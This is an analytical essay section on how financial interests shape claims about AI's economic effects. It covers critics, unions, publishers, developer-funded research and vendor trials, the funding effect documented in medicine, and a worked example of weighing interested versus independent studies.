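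Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, also lives partly on subscriptions. *The AI Industry Is Losing* opens by advertising his premium newsletter at $70 a year. Ten thousand subscribers would bring in $700,000 a year. That is tiny next to $15 billion, but it can create as strong a motive, because it could be most of one person's income, and readers who pay for a newsletter about a bubble might not renew if its writer concluded that there wasn't one.

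Zitron's article attacks a 2026 study by Exponential View, which also sells subscriptions, to readers who are mostly hopeful about AI. The study put AI revenue outside China at $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation on AI data centers, and Bloomberg reported it as a sign that the spending might be sustainable. Zitron calls the study marketing, and he is right that Exponential View published too little source data for anyone to check its figures. He also objects that it left out Meta, which spends heavily on AI but doesn't sell much of it.

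But his own numbers contain two mistakes that favor his argument. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 68% of the $110 billion of yearly AI revenue in the study, but the shares he lists, 40% for OpenAI and 18.4% for Anthropic, add up to 58%. He also compares the study's $25 billion of AI revenue with $33.4 billion of depreciation at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but that figure covers all of their depreciation, including that of Amazon's warehouses.

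A better objection would have been that the chips may have a shorter useful life than assumed. Exponential View spreads the cost of computing equipment over six years and the rest over 14. If equipment makes up 65% of the cost, as it did in Alphabet's spending, a three-year life would raise depreciation from $21 billion to about $38 billion. Revenue would then cover only two-thirds of depreciation instead of all of it.

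Unions bargain over jobs, so they gain when members and the public take the threat from AI seriously. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Publishers have financial interests on both sides. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in 2025 it licensed them to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Its lawsuit is stronger if AI products harm newspapers by competing with them, but it can charge more for licenses if those products are valuable. News Corp has a deal with OpenAI that its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Journalists don't usually negotiate these contracts, but readers should know about them.

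Academics seldom make money from being right about AI, but they can lose standing if they are wrong. Skeptics quote Daron Acemoglu for his low estimate of AI's economic effect, so he would attract public attention if he changed his mind. Some academics also have businesses related to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study of young workers, co-founded Workhelix, which advises employers on where to use AI. His finding that AI had reduced hiring of young workers might help sell that advice or put customers off.

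Consultants gain from disappointment with AI as well as from enthusiasm for it. Axios reported in June 2026 that Bain, which sells advice to companies seeking returns from AI, had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive."

### Claiming that AI fails and that it takes jobs

Critics often argue both that AI doesn't work well enough to pay for itself and that it is destroying jobs. Sarah Myers West made both points to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. She co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter regulation of AI companies. In *AI and the American Dream*, she says that major customers worry they are getting too little for their money, and she lists job loss among the costs that Americans will bear. It is not obvious why anyone would lose a job to AI if it can't do the work.

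AI can save an employer money without doing the work better than its staff, as long as it costs less. Suppose a company has 100 customer service agents who cost $50,000 each, or $5 million a year. It buys an AI system for $2.8 million and keeps 40 agents, at $2 million, to fix the system's mistakes. Its total cost falls to $4.8 million, so it has cut 60 jobs to save only $200,000, or about $3,300 per job. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. The AI developer still collects $2.8 million, so in principle the data centers could pay for themselves while the wider economy gained very little.

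Employers can also cut jobs before AI is able to do them. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 that many executives they surveyed had reduced staff or slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Some may have to rehire, as Klarna did, but the people they let go will already have lost their jobs. A company may also cut staff to help pay for data centers, in which case the jobs are lost whether or not the technology works.

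The two claims can also both be true if they refer to different times. Myers West says the harms could come especially if things go as the industry intends, so part of her warning about jobs concerns a future in which AI succeeds. But critics can't consistently say that AI does office work badly and that it has already replaced people on a large scale by doing their work well. Anyone who cites both the nine in ten executives who saw no effect on employment or productivity and the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs should explain how the two fit together. Most of those jobs would have to be missing for other reasons, or AI would have to be cutting hiring at so few firms that most executives saw no effect.

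Some of Myers West's evidence could also support either side. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the cost was getting harder to justify because it wasn't producing useful features for customers. Myers West sees this as a poor return, but an AI developer could see it as a sign that Uber's engineers wanted three times as much of the product as their managers had planned for.

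Readers should be cautious about a claim that holds under every outcome. Kotran, who runs aiEDU, a nonprofit that promotes teaching about AI in schools, argues that AI will either displace workers at record speed or disappoint investors and bring on a recession. He says students will need to learn about AI in both cases, and his article closes by calling education the one investment whose return is certain. He may be right about education. But he also writes that there is "no third branch," and the report's estimates easily allow one, in which AI grows more slowly than investors hope and companies that can afford the losses absorb them. Developers reason similarly when they treat losses as proof of how much they are investing and profits as proof that the investment works.

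### Research that companies pay for

Developers employ economists who study the effects of the developers' own products. These economists have data that nobody else has, such as records of what millions of people ask a chatbot to do, and their employers decide what they may publish.

At OpenAI this led to a public dispute. When the company closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, it moved the team's economic researchers elsewhere in the company, Fortune (2024) reported. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which cites a December 2025 WIRED report. At least one other member of the economic research team had also left. Four sources told WIRED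 that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. The company replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

The evidence is limited, since most of the sources were anonymous and nobody has produced a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. But hesitation leaves little evidence, because researchers learn which questions will cause trouble and stop asking them. Cunningham's complaint is also credible because he gave up a well-paid job and sent the complaint to his colleagues in writing. WIRED had little to gain from offending OpenAI, since its owner, Condé Nast, licenses articles to the company.

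OpenAI seems to have been willing to publish results that put a rival ahead. In September 2025 it released GDPval, a test in which professionals from 44 occupations compared AI's work with that of experienced people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best. The result still helped the industry, since it showed AI coming close to experts on nearly half of the tasks. The former staff, however, had complained about a different subject, harm to the economy.

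#### Training for teachers

Companies also pay to train people who will decide how others use AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, opened a $23 million National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million, partly in technology rather than cash, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about one in ten in the United States, at roughly $58 each.

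Kotran cites the academy as a sign that organized labor has seen that teachers need this training, but doesn't mention that AI companies funded it. The omission matters because the academy could instead be a sign of the companies' interest in selling to schools. Their gift equals about 3% of what American public schools would spend to buy Khan Academy's AI tutor for every student for one year, and teachers will probably keep using the products they learned on.

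The union had its own reasons to accept. Teachers had been asking for help, school districts weren't providing enough of it, and the union could shape the lessons better from inside. There is no public evidence so far that the companies have dictated what the academy teaches. Drug companies' support for doctors' continuing education raised the same worry for decades, and medical schools eventually responded with rules on who may choose speakers and topics. The academy would be easier to trust if the union published similar rules.

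#### Trials that vendors run

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reports a randomized trial that asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with the programming assistant Copilot finished 56% faster, a result that became one of the most quoted numbers about AI at work. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

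Nothing suggests that the result was false, but the programmers were writing a small, standard program from scratch, and the AI model's training data included many similar ones. METR's trial two years later used projects that its programmers already knew well, and found that AI slowed them down. A company that sells the tool would naturally pick a task that shows it off, while a group that tests AI for weaknesses would pick a harder one. Either trial alone would give readers the wrong idea about how AI affects programming in general.

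Google's trial in Sierra Leone had better safeguards, including a test that an outside firm wrote, but Google still chose the country, the subject and what to compare its tutor with.

### The funding effect in medicine and elsewhere

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to favor whoever paid for them. The best evidence for it comes from medicine, where drug companies have paid for thousands of trials and others have counted the results. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others, and found that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked. If 60 out of 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less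 often.

The sponsored studies were not noticeably worse in design. Most of the effect seems to come from decisions that ordinary quality checks don't cover, such as what to compare a drug with and what to publish. For example, in 2006 Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared new schizophrenia drugs with each other, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. One company's drug beat a second company's, which beat a third's, which beat the first. The results can't all be correct about which drug is best, but each could be an honest report of a trial with doses or measurements that favored the sponsor's drug.

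Selective publication does as much harm. Turner and colleagues (2008) checked 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator against the versions published in journals. The regulator judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded.

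Trials of school programs show a similar pattern. *Do Developer-Commissioned Evaluations Inflate Effect Sizes?* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) examined American trials of reading and math programs. The average gain was about 0.31 standard deviations when the developer had run or commissioned the trial, and 0.17 when the trial was independent. If Google's 0.26 gain in Sierra Leone were inflated by the same proportion, the real gain would be about 0.14. This is only a rough guide, since a trial with an outside test should be less inflated, and 0.14 is well within the Sierra Leone trial's confidence interval.

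Less evidence comes from AI itself, and most of it concerns rankings of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Companies could test several versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If all 27 had been equally good, and each score had carried a typical random error of 10 points, the highest would have been about 20 points too high by luck alone.

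Several of the researchers behind that paper worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and ranked lower on the site. The site's operators disputed some of its conclusions. But the number of private versions is on record, and anyone can calculate the effect of picking the best of 27.

No one has yet compared studies of AI and jobs by funder, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs, because there are too few good trials and they differ too much in what they measure. Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is higher than any independent estimate listed earlier, as we would expect if funding influenced results. Anthropic also assumed faster adoption than the others did, which is enough to explain a higher figure, though that assumption may itself reflect what the company would like to be true.

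### How to judge an interested claim

A financial motive doesn't make a claim false. Jim Chanos was betting against the energy company Enron in 2001 when he told people that its accounts made no sense, and he made a lot of money because he was right. An AI developer may know more than anyone about what its models can do. Dismissing people with a financial stake would exclude most experts on AI, because they work for a developer, invest in one, compete with one or write about them for a living.

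Motives affect how much a finding should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI tool helps workers. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration, on the assumption that a company's own study will nearly always report a benefit if there is one, and often report one even if there isn't.

| | Company's study | Independent study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting a benefit if the tool works | 95% | 80% |
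| Chance of reporting a benefit if it doesn't | 60% | 10% |
| Reader's belief that it works, after a favorable result | 61% | 89% |
| Reader's belief that it works, after an unfavorable result | 11% | 18% |

The company's good news raises the reader's confidence that its product works only from 50% to 61%. Its bad news changes her estimate more than bad news from an independent study would, because a company rarely publishes bad news about its own product unless the evidence is strong. The same reasoning applies to a critic who reports that AI works, or to a union that finds no job losses.

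Anthropic's trial on learning to program is the best example of a developer publishing against its own interest. The company earns much of its money from programmers, and the result suggests that its product can stop them from learning. The trial was small, and publishing it suits a company that wants to look responsible. But unlike a press release about safety, it gives customers a reason to restrict the product. METR also went against its own interest when it published results that undercut its 2025 slowdown finding, which had made it famous outside the field.

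It is hard to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. A chief executive's warning about job losses seems to go against his interests if he is speaking to workers, but to serve his interests if he is speaking to investors. It helps to ask how much the statement could hurt his standing with the audience he is addressing.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large American trials on heart disease and found that 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes over those years, such as better ordinary care for the comparison groups, may also have contributed. A government institute had funded the trials, which shows that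 researchers can fool themselves even without company funding.

Open data lets skeptics redo the calculations, as with the useful life in Exponential View's study. Anthropic publishes summaries of how people use Claude, which is more than most developers do, but only its own staff can read the underlying conversations. Outsiders therefore have to trust how Claude sorts those conversations and estimates how long the work would have taken without it.

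Data that outsiders cannot inspect is a risk even when there is no company to blame. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT, Aidan Toner-Rogers, reported that scientists at a large firm had discovered 44% more new materials with the help of AI. Optimists liked the result, and Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists known for caution about AI, praised the paper, though nobody outside had seen the firm's records. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity" of the data and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

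Independent replication catches errors that even well-meaning researchers make, but it is slow. By the time other researchers have repeated a trial, developers have usually replaced the model, so a different result may only mean that the tools have changed. Repeating the method on the newest models, as METR did with ten of its original programmers, is more useful than repeating the original trial exactly.

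Forecasts with deadlines are harder to explain away afterwards. Brynjolfsson has publicly bet $400 that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. He made the bet with the economist Robert Gordon, who has long doubted the benefits of digital technology. The loser's embarrassment will matter more than the money. The result should be known early in 2030, a few months before the deadline on Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs.
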